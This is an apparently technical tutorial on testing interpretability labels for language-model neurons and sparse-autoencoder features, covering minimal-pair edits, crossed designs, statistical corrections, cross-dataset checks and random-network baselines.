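Two versions of equal length can still place the word of interest at different positions, if one has an extra token before the word and one fewer after it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, worked with sentence pairs whose tokens line up, and used only the positions between the marker that opens the text and the last token of the prompt. They also checked the model's answers on both sentences before including a pair. If the model does not distinguish the two versions in its output, a unit's failure to distinguish them shows little about the unit.

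The researcher needs to choose which token to compare in step 4 before looking at the activations, to avoid picking one because it shows a large gap. Reasonable choices are the last token of the edited phrase, the final token of the sentence, or the token with the highest activation in the sentence. The highest activation tends to favour longer texts, which have more chances to produce a high value. An average over all tokens tends to favour shorter texts, because extra words dilute a strong response to one of them. In models such as GPT-2, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so activations before the edited word must be the same in both versions, and a difference there means that the tokens are misaligned.

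Most units can't output less than zero, so a neuron can stay at zero on both versions even if the edit changed the weighted sum that feeds it, say from −0.2 to −3. Recording that sum alongside the activation shows whether the property has no influence or too little to make the neuron fire. For a feature in a TopK SAE, the score before the cut-off serves the same purpose.

### Analysing the differences

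Let $x_i^+$ be the version of pair $i$ that has the property and $x_i^-$ the version that lacks it. The quantities of interest are

$$d_i = a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The ratio $\bar d/s$, a version of Cohen's $d$, gives the size of the effect relative to its spread, and $t$ shows how far the mean lies from zero relative to its uncertainty.

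Subtracting one version's activation from the other's removes the effect of whatever the two versions share, such as topic and style. If the activations in each group have a standard deviation of 2 and the activations within a pair correlate at 0.9, the differences have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4 + 4 - 2(0.9)(4)} \approx 0.89$, compared with $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ without pairing. The unpaired comparison would therefore need ten times as many texts for the same precision.

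Units with the same mean difference can behave very differently. If one unit's activation rises by about 2 on each of 50 pairs, and another's rises by 20 on five pairs and doesn't change on the other 45, both have a mean difference of about 2. The second unit passes a conventional significance test ($t \approx 2.3$), although its response depends on something that only five of the pairs contain. A histogram of the differences would distinguish the two units, as would the share of pairs in which the difference is positive. *SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) ranks SAE features by their response to grammatical constructions, using a score that multiplies the size of the mean difference by this share and by a measure of how steady the difference is across five subject areas (finance, biology, sports, fiction and news).

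Pairs that reuse the same words are not independent, so fifty pairs built from five nouns may give little more information than five pairs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues grouped their sentences into blocks that share nouns and computed confidence intervals with a block bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole blocks with replacement and measures how much the mean varies. They could not estimate an interval for one comparison with only 24 inputs, and they presented that result as a description of those inputs only.

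With enough pairs, even a negligible difference becomes statistically significant, so a minimum size is worth setting in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, did this in a study of text classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For a surface pattern linked to some label, such as a negative word linked to "contradiction", they edited the pattern out and measured the change in the classifier's probability for that label:

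$$\Delta p_j = p(\text{label} \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p(\text{label} \mid x_j).$$

They concluded that the classifier relied on a pattern only if the average probability fell by more than a set margin and a paired $t$-test was significant. Of ten patterns associated with a label in the training data, the edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One of the strongest associations in the data, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had no confirmed effect on either model. A pattern can therefore predict the label well in a dataset without the model using it, and only the edits showed this.

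### Varying the concept and the cue separately

A single set of pairs can still mislead if the edit changes both the concept and its usual cue. Replacing "I'm so sorry about the garden" with "I'm so happy about the garden" removes both the apology and the word "sorry". A crossed design avoids this by including all four combinations of concept and cue. The numbers below are invented and stand for a neuron's mean activation over many sentences of each type.

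| | With "sorry" | Without "sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 6.0 ("I'm so sorry about the garden") | 0.6 ("I do apologise about the garden") |
| No apology | 5.2 ("The garden was in a sorry state") | 0.3 ("The garden was in a decent state") |

A researcher who compares ordinary apologies with ordinary other sentences sees only the top-left and bottom-right cells. The difference is $6.0 - 0.3 = 5.7$, which looks like strong support for the label "apologies". To find how much of it belongs to the concept, hold the cue fixed. With "sorry" in both sentences, the apology adds $6.0 - 5.2 = 0.8$. Without it, the apology adds $0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$. The average is the effect of the concept:

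$$\frac{(6.0 - 5.2) + (0.6 - 0.3)}{2} = 0.55.$$

Holding the concept fixed gives the effect of the cue:

$$\frac{(6.0 - 0.6) + (5.2 - 0.3)}{2} = 5.15.$$

The two effects always sum to the naive contrast, here $0.55 + 5.15 = 5.7$. The word accounts for about 90% of that contrast, so "the word 'sorry'" is a far better label than "apologies".

The averages are a fair summary here because the apology adds little whether or not "sorry" is present. They would be misleading for a neuron that fires at 6.0 on apologies containing "sorry" and at zero on everything else. The average effects of the concept and the cue would both be 3.0, which suggests two separate influences, but the neuron fires only when both are present. The interaction, which is the concept's effect with the cue minus its effect without it, measures this dependence. It is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ for the neuron in the table and $6.0 - 0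 = 6.0$ for the second neuron. It is best to report all four cells, since any summary of them loses information.

The same design works for most pairs of properties that can vary separately in language. Zhang, Liu and colleagues crossed the grammatical number of a sentence's subject with that of a distracting noun between the subject and verb, as in "the keys near the cabinet". They weighted the combinations equally in many of their averages so that no one type of sentence dominated. Crossing could also test the "reasoning features" that some researchers report in SAEs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that a feature that fires on a cue such as "wait" can separate reasoning text from other text without representing reasoning.

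In the table, "a sorry state" differs from an apology in grammar as well as in meaning, since "sorry" there describes a noun. "I'm sorry to hear about your garden" would be a closer match, because it expresses sympathy in nearly the same words as an apology. If the claimed concept is "sentences containing the word 'sorry'", the cell for positive examples without the word is empty, and the concept can't be separated from the word.

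### Where the edits come from

Researchers edited inputs to test whole models before the method became common for single units. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced counterfactually augmented data, in which people revise existing texts to change the correct label and as little else as possible. The same year, Gardner and colleagues applied a similar idea to test sets with contrast sets. Experts make small edits to test examples, usually changing the right answer, to see whether the model's answer changes too. Both methods relied on people to write the edits, which is slow, and most later work has tried to automate this step.

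**Templates** give the most control. A researcher writes a frame such as "The ___ near the ___" and fills the gaps from lists of words with equal token counts, so length and position stay fixed. The drawback is that the sentences vary less. If they all share one frame, the neuron's response may depend on that frame, and adding more nouns will not reveal this.

**Word substitution** starts from real sentences and swaps a word. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, used the internal features of a sentiment classifier to choose the swaps. They took a sentence that the classifier rated positive, picked a feature active on one of its words, and replaced that word with one that pushes the feature the other way. Changing "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis" lowered the positive score from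 0.73 to 0.34. The swaps reversed the prediction 73.1% of the time for a version of the classifier whose last layer used only a few features, and 52.2% for the standard version. Real sentences provide variety, but substitution can make them strange, as when one edit turned "Slick piece of cross-promotion" into "Hype piece of cross-promotion".

**Rewriting by a language model** can change properties that no single word carries, such as tone or the order of clauses. Harel-Canada and Sahai used 46,579 sentence pairs covering 104 linguistic phenomena, 90 of which came from an existing collection. For the other 14, the language model Qwen3.5-9B wrote pairs that express the same content in different constructions, such as active and passive, and a semantic parser checked that both sentences had the same meaning. In *RePair* (2026), a method for training search systems, one model writes an instruction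 for the smallest edit that would fix a retrieval error, another carries it out several times with different random choices, and a selection step keeps one result. Producing several candidates and discarding the worst is probably the simplest way to improve machine-written pairs.

**Edited images** extend the method to vision models. Wong and colleagues added a chain-link fence or water to photographs by hand, and the classifier then labeled them "ballplayer" or "snorkel", respectively. Newer systems leave the editing to an agent, a language model that can run code. In *AnyBottle* (2026), the agent tries to name what an SAE unit in a vision model responds to. It can retrieve the images that activate the unit most, generate new ones, edit existing ones and measure the unit's activation on each. Its instructions recommend one to three prompts or edits per experiment, which is enough to suggest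 a better hypothesis but too few to show how much the differences vary.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed label by generating new images from it with a text-to-image model and measuring how often the neuron activates strongly on them. For one neuron in an image classifier, the rate was 0.26 for "small round beards" and 0.98 for "curly dense coat", although both labels came from the neuron's own top-activating images. The test is good at rejecting labels that don't fit. But a generated picture of a curly coat probably contains a dog, and perhaps a lawn, and the neuron might be responding to either. Editing the picture to straighten the coat, while keeping the dog and the lawn the same, would test whether the neuron responds to the curly coat itself.

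### Checking the edits

An edit can fail by not changing the intended property, or by changing others as well. Ravuru and Srivastava checked for both failures. GPT-4o wrote each edit, a short piece of code confirmed that the surface pattern was gone, and a model from a different family, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the relation between the two sentences was unchanged. If the edit failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback on its earlier attempts. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. Using a different model as judge is sensible because a model that misreads an instruction when writing an edit may misread it the same way when checking.

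For images, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) measures whether an edit has changed only a few things. A separate encoder, unrelated to the model under test, turns the original and the edited image into vectors of $m$ numbers. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the vectors, the score is

$$\frac{\sqrt{m} - \lVert\Delta\rVert_1 / \lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{m} - 1},$$

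where $\lVert\Delta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $\Delta$ and $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ is its length. The score is 1 if a single coordinate changed and 0 if all changed equally. It is only as meaningful as the encoder's coordinates, because an encoder that spreads "background" over hundreds of them will make a simple change of background look complicated.

Language models make unrequested changes even when the instructions forbid them. In *RATE*, a study of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews so that they did or did not begin with a vowel. One review began "My girlfriend once brought around The Zombie Chronicles". The rewrite began "An ex-girlfriend", which changed the meaning as well as the first letter. GPT-4o also corrected typos without being asked.

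They reduce the problem by rewriting twice. Let $\text{Re}(x, 0)$ be a rewrite of text $x$ without the property and $\text{Re}(x, 1)$ a rewrite with it. Their method applies to reward scores, but the same formula works for a unit's activation. For a text that has the property, the obvious estimate of the effect is

$$a(x) - a(\text{Re}(x, 0)),$$

and their replacement is

$$a(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(x, 0), 1)) - a(\text{Re}(x, 0)).$$

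The double rewrite compares two texts that have both been through the rewriter, so any effect the rewriter has on every text cancels. In one example, a review that began with a vowel and was full of typos had a reward of −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also removed the typos and raised the reward to −5.6. Rewriting it back left the reward at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points, while the double-rewrite estimate is zero, which is almost certainly right. As Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words in reviews that began with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero and the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

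The correction assumes that the rewriter's stray changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect simply adds to the effect of the property. The first assumption fails if, for example, making a text polite lengthens it and making it rude shortens it. Neurons may well violate the second, because their activations can't go below zero. If correcting the typos in a sentence silences a neuron, both rewritten versions may give an activation of zero, and the property will seem to have no effect.

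For each pair, the researcher can also make a control edit, a change of similar size that should not matter, such as replacing "garden" with "kitchen" in the apology. Control edits take little extra work and are particularly useful if the original texts came from the unit's top-activating examples. Those texts are at the top partly because everything in them happened to favor a high activation, so almost any edit will lower it. An edit that removes the apology is only informative if it lowers the activation more than the control edit does.

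### Choosing one unit among thousands

Researchers often write the pairs before choosing a unit. They run pairs for a concept through an SAE and pick the feature that best separates the two versions. This creates a selection error. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features and none of them responds to the concept. If the researcher tests each one and accepts those with $p < 0.01$, about $16{,}384 \times 0.01 \approx 164$ will pass by chance. The real number is usually lower because features that fire on none of the pairs cannot pass. With 100 pairs, the best of 16,384 unrelated features would typically show a mean difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, with a $p$-value of about 0.00006.

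Few chance results will pass a stricter threshold, such as 0.01 divided by the number of features (about 0.0000006), but many real, weak effects will also fail it. Ravuru and Srivastava used a less severe correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted patterns, and then retested those patterns on data they had set aside. A second test on fresh pairs is the more dependable safeguard. If all 164 candidates are flukes, only one or two will pass the 0.01 threshold again. The fresh pairs also give an unbiased estimate of the effect's size, whereas the figure that put a feature at the top of the list is likely to be too high.

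The same caution applies to any other choice the researcher makes by looking at the results, such as the layer, the token position or the number of features to keep. For example, *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses 80% of its grammatical minimal pairs for tuning and keeps the remaining 20% for the final test.

Testing on new pairs guards against a chance result, but not against a confound that both sets share. If every apology in both sets contains "sorry", a feature that responds to that word will pass both tests. The new pairs should use different words and topics and, if possible, a different way of producing the edits.

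### What the pairs leave open

Few edits change only one property of a text. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that removing a pattern cannot hold every other property fixed. When a text contained several patterns, they usually removed them together, so the measured change is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes. For a neuron, a large difference in activation is weaker evidence for the claimed property than a negligible difference is against it, because an unnoticed side effect of the edit can easily produce a difference but can hide a real one only by shifting the activation by about the same amount in the opposite direction.

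An edited text may also be strange, and the neuron may be responding to the strangeness. French without accents is full of spelling mistakes, and "Hype piece of cross-promotion" is barely English. A researcher can measure how improbable each version is under a language model and discard pairs with a large gap. They can also test sentences that are equally odd but unrelated to the concept. If the neuron fires on those too, oddness is a competing explanation that needs its own row in the crossed design.

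Researchers can test only the rival explanations they think of, and this limit is the hardest to overcome. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that studied a model that detects teddy bears. After experimenting with generated and edited images, the agent concluded that the model scored teddy bears higher in educational settings. It then tested this conclusion on new images of teddy bears, some in such settings and some not. The scores didn't match its predictions, and the highest-scoring images showed a child interacting with the bear. Pairs that moved the bear into and out of a classroom might never have revealed this if the children moved with it. When its predictions fail on new images, the agent looks for another explanation, and most runs ended after two to four rounds. Li and colleagues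 tested the system on 130 models in which they had planted a known dependency, and its performance improved with successive rounds. These were whole recognition models, but the procedure would be the same for a single neuron.

Wong and colleagues used an earlier, simpler method to find rival explanations. They showed people strongly activating images from two classes rather than one, and asked them to describe what the image feature responds to. Images from one class share many visual patterns, most of them unrelated to the feature. Images from two classes share fewer patterns, so there are fewer candidate explanations.

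What the pairs should hold constant depends on the claim. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should respond to that contrast whichever words express it, but a feature for a particular word need not respond when that word is replaced. If the neuron in the invented example is labelled "apologies", its very weak response to "I do apologise about the garden" counts against the label. If it is labelled "the word 'sorry'", the weak response is expected, and the useful edits are those that keep "sorry" and change everything around it.

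## Several datasets and random baselines

Testing a neuron on a different dataset sometimes suggests rival explanations that nobody had thought to test with minimal pairs. For example, if a neuron's strongest examples on Wikipedia all describe battles, but its strongest examples in a collection of novels all describe weddings, then "battles" can't be the whole label, and the researcher can compare the two lists.

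### The BERT study

The best-known case is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021). BERT is a Google language model that turns a sentence into one vector per token. The researchers took sentences from four datasets: Wikipedia, a corpus of novels, questions from Quora, and QNLI, a benchmark that pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. For each sentence, they recorded the final-layer vector of the special token that opens every BERT input, a vector people often use as a summary of the sentence. They treated each coordinate of this vector as a neuron. For a given neuron, they ranked the sentences in each dataset by its value, took the top ten, and had two annotators look for a pattern.

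Coordinate 221 had a convincing description on each of three collections, but the descriptions were incompatible. Across all four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate, whereas a coordinate with a single stable meaning would have only one.

The researchers then repeated the exercise with random directions. Instead of using one coordinate of the vector $x$ as a sentence's score, they used a weighted sum of all the coordinates, $u \cdot x$, with random weights $u$. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists from neurons, 82% of the lists from random directions, and 14% of the lists of randomly chosen sentences. Since random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron is special.

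Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. People tend to find patterns, and the 14% for random sentences roughly indicates how often they do so when there is little to find. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. Finally, each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space, because a dataset such as Quora questions covers only a small part of possible English.

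A little algebra shows why separate regions matter. If $\mu_D$ is the average vector of collection $D$, the score of a sentence in $D$ is

$$u \cdot x = u \cdot \mu_D + u \cdot (x - \mu_D).$$

The first term is the same for every sentence in $D$, so it doesn't affect the ranking within $D$. The list shows only what varies along $u$ there, which might be tone in novels and subject matter in Wikipedia. If the researcher merges the collections, the first term can dominate. The top of the list then comes mostly from the collection with the largest $u \cdot \mu_D$, which hides the disagreement between the separate lists.

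The study also distinguishes concepts by how far they extend. A global concept lines up with a direction throughout the space, a dataset-level concept does so within one dataset, and a local concept appears only among neighbouring sentences, such as those at the top of the ranking. The top ten examples look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other datasets and examples from further down the ranking.

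The result may not hold for the neurons inside an MLP. An MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately, so training can favor aligning concepts with individual neurons. The coordinates of the vector passed from layer to layer mostly aren't processed separately in this way. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that those coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, which agrees with the BERT study. Researchers need to repeat the random-direction comparison for MLP neurons and SAE features.

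### One label, several datasets

For a unit in a current model, the procedure could go as follows.

1. Choose at least three collections that differ in subject and style and, if possible, in the suspected confound.
2. Run the unit on each collection and keep the activating examples separate.
3. Sample from the whole activation range, for instance by splitting the non-zero activations into ten equal groups and taking the same number from each.
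4. Write a label from one collection and score it on the others. Take the positive and negative test passages from the same collection. If the positives came from Wikipedia and the negatives from computer code, "encyclopaedia articles" would score well for the wrong reason.
5. Repeat with each collection as the source of the label, and repeat every score on a fresh random sample.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that labels written only from top-activating examples were concise and accurate for those examples but missed much of what else activated the feature. Labels written from examples across the whole activation range covered more but were sometimes too vague to mean much. It seems sensible to write one label of each kind and keep whichever scores better on the other datasets.

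Here is what step 5 might produce for one unit. The numbers are invented F1 scores.

| Label, and where it came from | Biology papers | Sports news | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gene names" (biology papers) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "players' names" (sports news) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "characters' names" (novels) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "proper names" (all three) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each narrow label fails outside the collection it came from. The unit may be polysemantic, with three unrelated meanings, or it may have one broader meaning that looks different in each collection. The last row favours the broader meaning, but a fourth collection would be a better test. On a cookery website, for example, a unit for proper names should fire on brands and towns, while a unit with the three narrow meanings should rarely fire. The test needs a score, such as F1, that penalises broad labels.

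Agreement between datasets can also mislead if they share a confound. The label "French text" may score well on French news, Wikipedia and novels even if the neuron responds only to accented letters, which are common in all three. Testing on all three is then little better than testing on one. French text messages would be more useful than a dozen more books, because many people leave out the accents when texting.

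A related problem affects claims that labels transfer between datasets. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports similar F1 scores on three very different datasets for an SAE built on a 70-billion-parameter model, but with new labels for each dataset. This shows that labels made for each dataset work about equally well on it, which is a weaker finding than the same label working on all three.

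### Telling a change of meaning from noise

A label's score may also differ between two collections because the score itself is unreliable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this by scoring about 250 SAE features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, under varied conditions. They used four collections: the Pile (a mixture of many kinds of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation,

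$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score from one condition to the next. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores, and researchers usually call anything below 0.5 poor.

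Across the four collections, the ICC of the simulation score was 0.03 for Pythia and 0.16 for Apertus, and the ICC of the detection score was 0.15 and 0.41. When the researchers drew new random examples from the same collection, the ICC was just as poor, at about zero for simulation and 0.18 and 0.07 for detection. Most of the apparent disagreement between collections could therefore be sampling noise, rather than a sign that features are specific to certain kinds of text, as a feature for computer code would be.

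Average scores can hide changes in which features score best. Pythia's mean simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 on all four collections, but the ten best-scoring features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped no more than chance would predict. Both are general collections, so specialised features probably don't explain the difference. A low ICC can result from large errors or from features that differ little in quality, but in either case the ranking can't be trusted.

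van der Ben and colleagues recommend a stability check before anyone interprets a difference. The researcher repeats the scoring on several random draws and continues only if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top features overlap at least twice as much as chance predicts. For a claim about a single unit, the equivalent is to compare the gap between two collections with the gap between two draws from the same collection. If the gaps are about the same size, there is nothing to explain.

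Some units can't be tested on a given collection. Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with 131,000 features, built on Gemma 2 9B, over 10 million tokens of web text, and 15% of its features never fired. On a collection closer to the SAE's training data, the share was only 1%. If a unit never fires on a collection, that may be evidence against its label, but only if the collection contains the concept, which someone has to check.

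### Features whose meaning depends on the document

The table above assumes that a unit means one thing throughout a collection, but even this may be false for some features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies dense features, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some track a token's position or part of speech. Others, in the middle layers, fire on long runs of consecutive tokens and seem to pick out whatever a particular document is about.

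These context-binding features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and activity often switches from one feature to the other when the text changes topic. A pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from passages about looking for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues gave a language model five examples of one feature's firing from a single document, it wrote specific labels such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music". Given five examples from different documents, it wrote labels such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

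Vague labels may only mean that the explainer had a harder task, so the researchers also tested the features by steering, that is, by changing activations while the model writes. The steps were:

1. Give the model a document of at least 400 tokens and collect the phrases on which each feature of the pair fired.
2. Let the model continue the document normally.
3. Let it continue twice more. Each time, remove both features' directions from the activations and then add one of the two at twice its earlier strength in that document.
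4. Ask a judge model whether each continuation is closer to the phrases of one feature, closer to those of the other, or unclear.

When steering changed the judge's answer, the change usually went in the intended direction for some pairs, including 81.5% of cases for one pair in layer 13. The judge's use of "unclear" is the main evidence that the meaning is tied to the document. For the eleven pairs listed, the judge answered "unclear" 2% to 5% of the time when the phrases came from the same document, and 53% to 80% of the time when the phrases came from other documents.

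Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair may work like a register, a storage slot that holds whichever concept is currently active, but they say they can't rule out a general property too abstract for the judge to recognise. The rate of "unclear" might also rise somewhat for any feature, because a continuation of a document about a casino will resemble phrases from that document more than phrases from an article about healthcare. Running the same comparison on a feature with a well-tested fixed meaning would show how much of the rise is specific to these pairs.

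Other evidence suggests that meaning can shift with context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, along the same direction in its activations. General knowledge unrelated to the conversation mostly kept its position along that direction. Tests on short excerpts would miss both effects. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 32-token passages, and van der Ben and colleagues also used 32-token sequences. For a unit that fires often and in long runs, it is worth collecting several examples from each of several whole documents and comparing each document's label with a label for the mixture.

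### Labels paired with the wrong unit

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless label would get. The simplest baseline is to score the unit with another unit's label, as Huang and colleagues did. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, used this baseline for simulation scores on 49 features of GPT-2 small, with natural text cut at random points. The scores were modest, but nearly all of each depended on the label. One commercial scoring model averaged a correlation of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and an open model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.194 and 0.019.

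A label from a random unit is an easy baseline to beat, since it probably describes something entirely different. A harder test compares the unit with those whose firings overlap most with its own, as McCann's discrimination score does.

Chen also looked for ways to score well without any label. In fuzzing, a common variant of detection, a judge model reads a label and a passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, stores many such tests, and in 91.3% of the activating passages the token with the strongest activation is the middle one. Chen compared the stored judgements with a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Over 1,001 tests of 500 features, the rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on positive and on negative examples) of 0.979, while the judge models had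 0.838.

The site doesn't store which tokens had marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. Under a less favourable assumption about the marks in the negative examples, the rule scored 0.880. There is also little sign that the language models used the cue, since they rarely followed it in the few items where it pointed to the wrong answer. The cue may well not have inflated the stored scores, but a high score on such a test doesn't prove that the judge needed the label.

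Sometimes simple arithmetic gives the baseline. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, scores a label by a judge's accuracy on 14 passages: two that activate the feature most strongly, two sampled in proportion to activation strength, and ten random ones. If the feature fires on none of the random passages, a judge that always answers "silent" scores 10 out of 14, or 0.71, so a score of 0.75 is barely above the baseline. On a set with equal numbers of active and silent passages, 0.75 would be halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

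### Randomised autoencoders

An SAE offers another place to introduce randomness. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some of the parts stuck at random values. They built three versions, where $w_i$ and $d_i$ are again the encoder weights and decoder direction of feature $i$:

- a frozen decoder, in which every $d_i$ keeps its random starting value
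- a soft-frozen decoder, in which $d_i$ can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value
- a frozen encoder, in which every $w_i$ stays random and training sets only the firing threshold and the decoder.

In the main comparison, the randomised versions performed about as well as ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on recognising a concept with a classifier that used a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact about an entity while leaving the others intact.

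The versions differ a good deal, though. On the editing test, the soft-frozen decoder did as well as an ordinary SAE or better, while the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder about 0.63. A soft-frozen direction is also less random than it sounds. If $r$ is the random start and $t$ is the direction of some concept at right angles to it, both of length 1, then

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

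satisfies the constraint and still has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions almost always have a similarity close to zero, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning.

A label usually describes when a unit fires, so the frozen encoder is the most relevant comparison for testing one. It did much worse than the others on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. But 30% is also a warning, because a trained feature with a score of 0.7 is then nothing unusual. A researcher can use the random features as a reference distribution. If a feature scores $s$, and $N$ features from a frozen-encoder SAE go through the same pipeline, then

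$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random features scoring at least } s\}}{1 + N}$$

estimates how often a random feature would do as well. For a score of 0.7 it would be about 0.3. If the researcher chose the feature because it scored best out of thousands, the fair comparison is with the best of equally many random features.

Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs. For labels, this means that a good interpretability score doesn't establish that the feature corresponds to anything the model has learned to represent.

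### Untrained networks

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out in their survey that randomising the model tests something different from randomising the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters). These included the trained model, the same model before training, and two versions in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of matching mean and variance. One of these two also randomised the embeddings (the vectors representing each input token), and the other kept the trained ones. The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write the labels, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

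For the largest model, the scores from the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also included a control that replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token appeared, and the scores for this control were near chance.

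The control suggests that high scores can come from features that fire on a single word. A network with random weights still turns different tokens into different vectors, so an SAE can find such a feature, and a label that names the word will be correct. Heap and colleagues propose that text is already a sparse mixture of many concepts and that random layers preserve or even sharpen this structure, but they leave open which effect matters more.

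The labels of a trained network can therefore be correct even if an untrained network scores similarly, but we can't infer that the model learned a concept just because the label predicts the unit's firing. The comparison also uses averages over 100 features, and a trained model may contain individual features that have no counterpart in a random one. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what is in a random network.

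They did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top-activating examples. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is 0 if the feature fires on a single token and 3 if it fires equally on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models it was generally lower and showed no such rise. High entropy alone isn't proof of an abstract concept, since the noise control had high entropy throughout.

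To test a label such as "French text", a researcher could search an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model for the feature that best fits the label. That feature would probably fire on one or two common French words, with high precision and very low sensitivity. If it matched the trained unit on both measures, recognising French tokens would be enough to explain the trained unit's score, and crediting the model with a concept of French would require much stronger evidence than that score.

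## Checking for position, word identity and frequency

The rival explanation from the untrained network was a feature that fires on one or two common French words, which requires no information about what a text is about. Before concluding that a unit represents a concept, a researcher can check how much of its firing follows from equally shallow facts about each token: its position in the text, its identity and how common it is. A short program can compute these for millions of tokens without a judge model, so the checks take far less compute than scoring a label.

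### Position

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studies OPT, a family of public language models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. It reports neurons that fired only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text was about. Someone reading top-activating examples could easily miss this pattern, because the lists usually show a short excerpt around the token but not its position in the document.

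To find such neurons systematically, they ran the models on texts of exactly $T = 2{,}048$ tokens from Wikipedia, a collection of mathematics problems and a collection of computer code. Let $f_p$ be the share of texts in which a neuron fires at position $p$, and $f$ its firing rate over all positions. The mutual information between firing and position is

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \ln\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\ln\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

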